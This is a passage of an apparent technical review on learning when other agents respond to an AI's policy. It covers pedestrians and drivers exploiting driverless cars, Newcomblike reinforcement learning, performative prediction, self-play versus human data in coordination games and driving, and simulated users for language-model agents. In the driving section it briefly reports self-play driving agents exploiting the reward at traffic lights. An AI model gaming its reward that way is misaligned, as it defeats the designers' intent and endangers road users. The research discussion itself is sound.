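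The prediction requires pedestrians to recognise a driverless car, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out. In the example above, suppose human drivers yield half the time, driverless cars always yield, and pedestrians cannot tell them apart. Stepping out is then worthwhile only once about 82% of cars are driverless. If pedestrians can recognise driverless cars by their roof sensors, stepping out in front of one is worthwhile even if it is the only one on the road.

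Early evidence about pedestrians was mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an online survey in which 493 Australians reported a greater intention to cross in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers, and a virtual-reality experiment in France in which people hesitated more in front of driverless ones. In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (2022), Hulse tested Millard-Ball's prediction with real driverless pods in a shared street in London. The 267 local people surveyed thought pedestrians were in about as much danger around driverless vehicles as around ordinary ones. Of 66 pedestrians who met a pod at a crossing point, 89% did not wait for it to pass, compared with 60–65% in earlier studies of human drivers. Hulse nevertheless concluded that people were not taking undue risks, partly because their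 initial boldness diminished. The 89% figure is weak evidence for the prediction because the pods moved at only about 9 miles per hour and there was no human-driven vehicle at the same spot to compare them with.

Human drivers seem to cut in differently in front of driverless cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses sensor recordings from Waymo's driverless cars to compare 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of the Waymo with 3,172 in front of another human driver. The median gap was smaller in front of the Waymo, at 7.58 metres against 9.57, but gaps under 5 metres were also rarer, at 9.1% against 14.4%. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know won't close the gap to keep them out, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably.

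Alhuraish and colleagues think the speeds suggest that drivers exploit the Waymo, because drivers who cut in front of it were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h when they cut in front of human drivers. This seems doubtful, since a driver who is pulling away needs a smaller gap. The gaps in front of the Waymo were still shorter when the researchers matched the speeds of the cars behind, but the researchers did not match the difference in speed between the two cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) also reports a dispute over whether recordings made by driverless cars give a biased picture of how people treat them.

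Waymo's cars used to wait whenever they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that by late 2025 the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive". A product manager said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic, though he did not say that people had been exploiting them. Pedestrians limit how assertive the cars can be. Slashdot's *Should Waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks* quotes a newspaper columnist who tried to cross in front of Waymos more than 20 times. The cars stopped about three times in ten, but the columnist could make one stop by darting into the street. A pedestrian who knows this can expect $p$ to be about 0.3 when stepping out politely and close to 1 when darting out.

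### Decision processes that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this kind of problem. A Newcomblike decision process has the same parts as an MDP, but the transition function $T(s,a,\pi)$ and the reward function $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ also depend on the agent's policy $\pi$. Unlike in the leader-follower games used for merging cars, other people need not respond rationally to the policy.

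In one example, a car manufacturer compares careful and aggressive driving by having a car choose between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving gets better results. Once the manufacturer sells thousands of careful cars, drivers learn that these cars take few risks and start cutting them off. The trial accurately measured the results of driving carefully on single days, but not the results of a policy of careful driving that other drivers can anticipate.

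The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in philosophy. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque one holds \$1 million if a predictor expects you to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Bell and colleagues use a version with smaller rewards in which the predictor knows the probability $x$ with which the agent takes one box:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\text{one box})] = 10x, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R(\text{two boxes})] = 5 + 10x.$$

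For any fixed $x$, taking two boxes earns 5 more. But the policy earns $5 + 5x$ on average, so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10.

A value-based learner, such as one that uses Q-learning, increasingly picks the action with the highest estimated value. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and its policy settles down, then that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. If another action gave more reward under the current policy, the learner would eventually find out and switch. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner can only settle on that policy, which earns a reward of 5. If it stops exploring early, it may get stuck on taking one box, because it never learns that taking both gives more reward.

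The yielding car can only settle on always yielding, because the penalty is 1 for braking for someone in the road and 10,000 for hitting them, whatever the car's policy. Here the ratifiable policy is also the one we should want. At a stop sign, where the worst outcome of not yielding may be an awkward moment, the same learning process can produce a car that yields more than its designer would want.

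Ratifiable policies always exist if transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy. Pedestrians who all switch at exactly $p = 0.91$ violate this condition, but Boltzmann-rational pedestrians satisfy it. At $\beta = 1$, they step out with probability 0.73 when $p = 1$, 0.48 when $p = 0.9$ and 0.01 when $p = 0.5$.

Even so, a learner may never reach a ratifiable policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, waits in the city where he expects you. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of learner takes the action that looks best except for occasional random exploration, so it can't mix evenly and never converges. Learners that choose an action more often the better it looks can mix. In simulations of a variant where the right probabilities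 are one third and two thirds, they reliably found them as long as their preference for the best-looking action grew slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which the even mix is the only ratifiable policy and such learners move away from it whenever they come near.

These results concern learners that assign values to actions. A learner that estimated the value of whole policies could in principle learn to take one box, though Bell and colleagues leave open how practical that would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent that plans for the worst case among a set of hypotheses, including hypotheses that depend on its policy. The implementation only handles problems with a single state.

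### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Statisticians meet the same difficulty when they publish predictions. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of people's data and outcomes $z$ that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss, a measure of its error. They define two kinds of solution:

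$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the outcomes it brings about, so retraining on those outcomes leaves it unchanged. It corresponds to a ratifiable policy. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the outcomes that it would itself bring about.

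Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal predictions with a biased coin, which *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) turns into an example about loans. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants have $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The bank predicts that an applicant will repay with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, but the actual probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\mu$ reflects the difference between the groups that exists regardless of the prediction, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the prediction's effect. With squared error as the loss, the stable value of $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

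Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2. If the bank gave everyone the same forecast, 70% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker one would repay. A bank that keeps retraining moves from $\theta = 0.2$ to 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. There it forecasts 75% and 25%, and both forecasts are correct. The optimal model forecasts 83% and 17%, while the true rates become 77% and 23%. Its squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because it makes the outcomes less uncertain. It is optimal only for the forecaster, since the weaker group defaults more often under it.

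Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the outcomes are not too sensitive to the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. A stable point is also not necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss instead of the lowest. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast that earns the best score is almost never one that comes true exactly.

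### Partners who adapt to each other

In a human-robot team, the person and the robot may be learning about each other at the same time. Suppose they are carrying a table through a doorway and want to turn it in opposite directions. Turning it the robot's way earns the team 10 points, turning it the person's way earns 6, and each attempt on which they disagree loses the team 1 point. After each disagreement, the person switches to the robot's way with a probability the robot does not know. The robot considers it equally likely to be 0.5, for an adaptable person, or 0.05, for a stubborn one.

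Giving in immediately is worth 6 points. Insisting until the person switches is worth −1 on average, because a stubborn person takes 20 attempts to switch. The best plan, worth 6.1 points, is to insist once and then give in if the person has not switched. After one refusal, the probability that the person is adaptable falls to about 0.34, so another attempt is not worthwhile.

This is a POMDP as long as the chance of switching is a fixed trait. But a person who works with the robot every day may notice that it always gives in after one refusal. Someone who prefers their own way then has a reason to refuse once, even if they would have adapted to a more persistent robot. The 0.5 described how people respond to a particular policy, and it changes when they learn a new one.

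### Users who train their recommender

People also adjust their behaviour to influence an algorithm. For example, someone might skip a cat video they would enjoy because they expect watching it to bring many more. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead such users have to look. In the model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to stay. The recommender maximises time spent. It offers either a tempting item, which holds everyone's attention for longer, or a rewarding one, which some users value more. Users commit to a strategy first, and the recommender responds to it.

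Let the tempting item be worth $r_a$ to such a user and the rewarding one $r_b$, and let $\gamma$ be the user's discount factor. Suppose the recommender offers the tempting item by default because most other users like it. Accepting it every time is worth $r_a/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing it reveals the user's type, so the user gets nothing now and the rewarding item from then on, which is worth $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is better if $\gamma > r_a/r_b$, or in terms of the user's effective horizon,

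$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

If the rewarding item is worth 10 and the tempting one 8, the user must look more than 5 steps ahead. If the tempting one is worth 9.5, the user must look more than 20 steps ahead. Users with shorter horizons accept whatever the recommender offers, so it never learns that they prefer something else.

A button that lets users register disinterest for a small penalty makes this easier. If the penalty is 1 point, the items are worth 10 and 8, and people spend half as long on the rewarding item as on the tempting one, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the recommender knows their strategies, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate anyone's real horizon. Shirali cites work by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as some empirical evidence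 that users do behave strategically. The model also holds users' tastes fixed throughout a session, so it leaves out the possibility that the recommender changes them.

### Adding reputation to the state

One can reply that none of this requires a new kind of decision process. If people learn from what the agent has done, the designer can add its record to the state. Suppose other drivers at a stop sign go first if the car has a reputation for yielding. The car loses 1 point each time it yields. If it holds firm once, it loses 3 points but gains a lasting reputation for assertiveness, so other drivers wait from then on and it loses nothing more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always yielding is worth −10 and holding firm is worth −3, so the car should hold firm. With $\gamma = 0.5$, always yielding is worth −2, so it should yield. This is an ordinary MDP, and a value-based learner can solve it. In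 this model, the car loses the right of way because it yielded in the past.

The reply works whenever the policy affects people only through events that the state records. For a robot and one regular partner, a summary of their past encounters may be enough. Bell and colleagues note that even the usual version of Newcomb's problem can be modelled as an ordinary MDP if the predictor predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably.

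Modelling people's behaviour as a function of the agent's past actions fails when people know more about the agent's policy than they could learn from those actions. If the makers of two new cars announce that one always yields and the other doesn't, pedestrians will treat the cars differently from the first day. No function of past actions can represent this difference, because neither car has any yet.

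If drivers judge a thousand identical cars by their combined record, a car that refuses to yield suffers the whole loss and receives about a thousandth of the benefit. A learner that counts only its own car's rewards will therefore keep yielding. To prevent this, the designer has to treat the whole fleet as one agent and let it learn over months instead of single journeys.

A designer can also treat the choice of policy as the action, as Waymo in effect does when it updates its software. Each trial is then a whole deployment. Perdomo and colleagues point out that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning, though they think this loses much of the structure that makes the problem tractable. Their own framework assumes that people respond the same way each time the same model is used, which is false if people remember the previous model. In that case, the state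 has to include people's memory as well.

An agent with a long enough memory may never visit the same state twice. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) shows that learning is still possible in some environments that depend on the entire history, and identifies the main difficulty as traps, which are mistakes that no later policy can recover from. A car can regain a reputation for courtesy by yielding for a few months, but an operator whose car does not yield and kills a pedestrian may lose its permit.

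## Experiments in games and driving with and without data from people

To learn a model of people from data, a designer needs recordings of them, which are slow and expensive to collect. Self-play needs no recordings, because the agent trains against or alongside copies of itself, so its opponent or partner improves as it does. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) counts self-play among the techniques that made chess and Go programs stronger than the best human players. Researchers have also tested whether self-play prepares an agent to work with people.

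### From chess to a matching game

In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the agent's expected score when it follows policy $\pi$ and its opponent follows $\sigma$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite games of this kind

$$\max_\pi \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_\sigma \max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma) = v.$$

A policy that achieves the maximum on the left scores at least $v$ on average against any opponent. If neither side has an advantage, $v$ is the score for a draw, so the agent will not lose on average, whoever it plays. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that sound self-play algorithms converge to such a policy. The agent might win by more with a model of its opponent's weaknesses, but it does not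 need one to score at least $v$ on average.

This guarantee disappears when the players share a reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects the person to make the most damaging reply, so it picks a branch that is worth 3 points after that reply. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks a branch that is worth 8 if the person makes the best reply, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1.

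Partners can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an agent and a person meet in a corridor, and each keeps to their own left or right. They get 1 point if they make the same choice and 0 if they block each other. An agent trained by self-play settles on left or right by chance and always scores 1 with its copy. If nine in ten people keep left, the agent averages 0.9 with them if it learned left and 0.1 if it learned right, which gives an average of 0.5 across training runs. More self-play cannot help, because the agent already gets the top score with the only partner it trains with.

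Keeping left is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works because people expect it of each other. An agent can learn a convention from very little data. It scores 0.82 on average by copying one randomly chosen person and 0.88 by following the majority of three, close to the maximum of 0.9. Without data, agreement becomes less likely as the number of conventions grows. If a task involves ten separate left-or-right choices, two self-play runs agree on all of them only once in 1,024 times. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case, since agents that learned to talk only to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

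### Other-play and the card game Hanabi

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to avoid arbitrary conventions without collecting data. Their method, other-play, trains the agent with partners who have made the arbitrary choices differently:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their expected return, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping left and right.

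In the corridor, other-play still scores only 0.5, because left and right are interchangeable. Other-play helps when one option stands out. In Hu and colleagues' example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately average 0.11 points. Other-play agents all pull the tenth and get 0.9.

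The researchers then tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players build stacks of coloured cards in order and can score up to 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and rely on hints about colour or number. The rules treat all colours alike, so the relabellings swapped colours. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 with agents that had trained separately. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as a hint to play the second. Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable.

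Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a published self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, so its score with other agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

Other-play removes only those conventions that a relabelling would disrupt. Agents can still agree that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card", and one of Hu and colleagues' agents did this. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that other-play is not optimal for the problem it addresses, because it does not consistently break ties between equally good but incompatible policies. They proved that a version with a tie-breaking rule is optimal. But the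 original aim was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem did not capture that aim.

People also use labels to coordinate, which other-play ignores. If the levers were numbered, many people might pull number one, and an agent that pulled the 0.9 lever would earn no reward with them.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested whether human data helps in a simplified version of Overcooked with five kitchen layouts. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network on half of the recordings to imitate the players. They then trained an agent alongside this human model, treating the model as part of the environment's dynamics. In tests, the agent played with a second model, trained on the other half of the recordings, in place of a person.

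Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did far better with the stand-in than they did. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one agent. The agent trained with human data beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The advantage of human data was smaller with people than with the stand-in, perhaps because people learned how the self-play agents behaved and worked around it.

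Another possible explanation was that training beside a model that imitates people exposes the agent to more situations, because such a model behaves more erratically than a self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their results, but acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found strong evidence that training with varied partners helps an agent work with people. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at the start of training, about halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 saved versions. In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method. Teams with the new agent delivered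 more soup than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a model built from human data (p < 0.001 for both). People also preferred the new agent to both, though the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

Much of the benefit came from including incompetent partners in training. With an imitation model standing in for the person, the team made 10.6 deliveries per game when training had included such partners, but only 4.7 when all the training partners were fully trained agents. People in the study rarely moved, and an agent that trains only with skilled copies of itself never experiences this. Self-play therefore did poorly in Overcooked partly because the agents were unfamiliar with slow partners, a problem that has little to do with conventions.

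The result undermines the earlier conclusion that training a good Overcooked partner requires human data. It does not show that human data are useless, since Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and kept half of the data for testing. They suggest combining varied partners with imitation models.

Their partners also all wanted to score as many points as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method spoiled the person's soups by adding onions. The paper argues that some training partners should have preferences that lower the score.

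Partners can also be designed to follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained with such partners scored above 3.25, people's average score with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). But fewer than half of 5,000 situations from its games with people clearly matched one of the conventions it had trained on, so some of the benefit may have come from training in more kinds of situation.

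### Alliances without words

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give their orders simultaneously. Only one player can win outright, but the winner almost always needs help from others. In the version that Bakhtin and colleagues studied, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. An earlier program, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

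Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but penalised departures from human play. Let $\tau$ be a policy that imitates people, and let $u(a)$ be the expected score from action $a$. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, except that it also weights each action by how often people choose it.

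Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If both moves are equally good, the agent copies these proportions. If the rarer move is worth 0.02 more, the agent chooses it 12% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 45% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$. Diplodocus modelled the other players using a range of values of $\lambda$ but chose its own moves using a low one. It therefore predicted roughly human play from others while playing closer to the optimum itself.

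Four agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The average score per seat is about 14%. The ranks include only the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 27% | 1 |
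| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Approximate best response to an imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

The tournament's standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so it does not establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much too large to be due to chance. Starting from human play was also not enough, because a program that began as an imitation of people and then trained by ordinary self-play drifted away from human conventions. It scored 15% in matches among programs, compared with 28–29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

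### Driving without recordings

Driving provides the best evidence that an agent can learn without human data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. The network covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, without any recordings of people. It then beat the best specialised system on each of three driving benchmarks. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the agent's fault.

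As in Strouse and colleagues' work, the agent trained with varied partners. Each road user's reward function had different weights, which the others could not see. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic.

The designers also wrote human conventions into the reward function. It rewarded agents for staying near the centre of their lane and driving in its direction, and penalised them for running red lights and stop signs. An agent that learns from such rewards does not have to discover which side of the road people use.

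Getting these rewards right is difficult. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents in a similar way on the map of a real city, but their results were worse than Gigaflow's. They traced the gap to failures such as agents exploiting the reward at traffic lights and having no incentive to stop at stop signs. Self-play may also not always be necessary. In *DriveZero* (2026), agents that trained among up to ten copies of themselves did about as well as an agent that was the only learner in traffic, despite training for twice as many updates.

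Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, replaced the hand-written conventions with recordings of human driving. Their agent earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. During self-play, they also penalised it for departing from a model that imitated human drivers, much as in Diplomacy. They tested the agents in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes in which the other road users repeated their original movements.

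With 30 minutes of human driving data, the agent's rate of at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. An imitation system trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%. The agent's collisions also became less severe, and it kept a greater distance from other cars and yielded more at intersections. But the share of trips it completed without colliding or leaving the road hardly changed, going from 96.7% to 96.8%. Collisions of all kinds fell by 0.7 percentage points, while departures from the road rose by 0.8. With ten minutes of human data, the share of successful trips fell to 94.1%.

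Other researchers disagree about whether to keep agents' behaviour close to human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to do this, arguing that an agent which only maximises reward may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalising agents for departing from recorded behaviour keeps them from exploring beyond it. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a self-play agent that started close to the edge of the road slowed down and steered back into its lane, while an agent trained by imitation drifted off the road. Expert drivers seldom get into that position, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it.

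### How much is left to convention

Self-play does better in driving than in Hanabi partly because physics determines more of what a driver should do. A colour hint in Hanabi can mean whatever the two players have come to expect, but any driver who brakes too late will hit the car in front. If an obstacle blocked the right-hand side of the corridor, every self-play run would learn to keep left, and so would every person. Less depends on convention in traffic, mainly who goes first and how small a gap is acceptable. These are also the areas where human data changed the behaviour of Cornelisse and colleagues' agent.

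Varied partners can replace human data if some of them behave enough like people. In Overcooked, 32 partners were enough, and increasing the number to 128 raised deliveries with the imitation model only from 10.6 to 10.8. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large number. Covering every combination of ten left-or-right conventions would take 1,024 partners, whereas a few observations of people would usually show which side they choose for each convention. Diplomacy probably has far more than ten conventions, none of which are determined by physics.

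The driving results are also harder to interpret because no people took part in the tests. In Gigaflow's benchmarks, simple rules controlled the other cars, some of which followed routes that people had driven. In Cornelisse and colleagues' main test, the other road users replayed recorded movements and did not react to the agent. Agents trained with these replays caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. A low collision rate can therefore partly reflect training with the same kind of road users as in the test. People would also adapt to the agent, as they did in Overcooked, where this helped the self-play agents. On the road, drivers might learn to give more room to a car that behaves oddly, or learn that it always brakes and cut in front of it.

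## Simulated users in the training of language-model agents

Language-model agents, like self-driving cars, mostly train with stand-ins for people. Such an agent is a large language model that works towards a goal over many steps, writing to a user and calling tools such as a search engine or a customer database. MiniMax (2026), a Chinese AI company, sets out the decision process behind this training in its report on the M2 series of models. The state is the current content of the context window, the text that the model can read at that moment. It includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of tool calls and any files the agent has produced. An action is one completion, meaning everything the model writes before it stops, which may contain reasoning, a tool call or both. After action $a_t$ the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the next state is

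$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

MiniMax treats everything that processes or responds to the model's output as part of the environment. It lists tools and the software that shortens the context when it gets too long, but does not mention the user. By the same rule, though, a user's reply is part of $o_t$ and the user is part of the transition function.

The context leaves out much of what determines the user's next message, above all what the user wants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the conversation as an observation and the user's intent as hidden, as in a POMDP.

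### Why training needs someone to answer

Developers can also train a chatbot without a transition function. In ordinary training from human ratings, the model writes one reply to a given conversation, a reward model fitted to people's ratings scores the reply, and the episode ends.

Suppose a user wants a blog post and has one of two audiences in mind, each equally likely. A post for the right audience is worth 10 points and a post for the wrong one 4, so writing immediately is worth 7 on average. If raters score a question about the audience below 7 because it doesn't deliver a post, training on single replies teaches the agent not to ask. Now suppose that raters score the whole conversation and deduct 1 point for the extra turn. Asking is then worth 9 if the user answers and 6 if they don't and the agent has to guess, so the agent should ask if users answer more than a third of the time.

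To learn when to ask questions, the agent needs someone to reply in very many practice conversations. People are slow and expensive, so another language model usually plays the user. This user simulator determines how often a question gets an answer. If it names the audience in its first message, asking is pointless and the agent never learns to do it. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer gave a phone number before the agent had asked for it, which removed the step the task was designed to test. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to rewrite precise requests as vague ones. An agent trained this way learned to ask questions only when necessary.

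### People in place of the simulated customer

Many developers test agents on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, it has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A simulated customer receives written instructions, such as which order to return. The agent must find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policy and change the company's database. It succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state and its messages contain all the required information.

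Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online in the United States. Three separate groups worked through all 165 tasks with the same agent, which used the model GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. They combined six comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

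$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big).$$

The first four terms cover the customer's style, how they give information, how they seek clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each is an average of several scores of the form $100 \times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$, where $M$ is a figure for the simulator and $H$ the same figure for people. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. To calculate the ECE, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gaps between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent matched people's answers.

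The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Success rates, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |

Style accounts for about two fifths of the total gap. The style score counts dashes, polite expressions and very short messages, some of which probably make little difference to an agent.

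The other behavioural gaps are more likely to matter. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed a name and postcode but not a full sentence, had to identify themselves again after an authentication error, and took eight turns. GPT-4o completed the same task in three turns of full sentences. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the rate for people, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8b, a model built to imitate users, erred the other way and expressed certainty ten times as often as people. When a conversation went badly, people repeated themselves or complained, whereas simulators tended to politely suggest something else. This comparison is the least reliable, because the researchers counted certain words in all messages without checking that the agent had just made a mistake.

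The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an "easy mode". It completed fewer with the four models built to imitate users than with people, but the researchers attribute this to difficulty in following the instructions, not to greater realism.

Newer models do not seem to have fixed the problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4–84.4% when leading models from 2026 play the customer for a GPT-5.5 agent. It gives 63.6% as the success rate with people, the same figure that Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, some of the larger gap is due to a better agent.

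The participants were also playing a part, so they lost nothing if a refund was wrong. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which people had not followed their instructions well enough, which may have removed some behaviour that real customers show. Three conversations per task are enough to compare averages but provide little information about any single task.

### Database rewards and users' judgements

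Tau-bench's reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, had little relation to the participants' judgments. They considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same for both sets of conversations.

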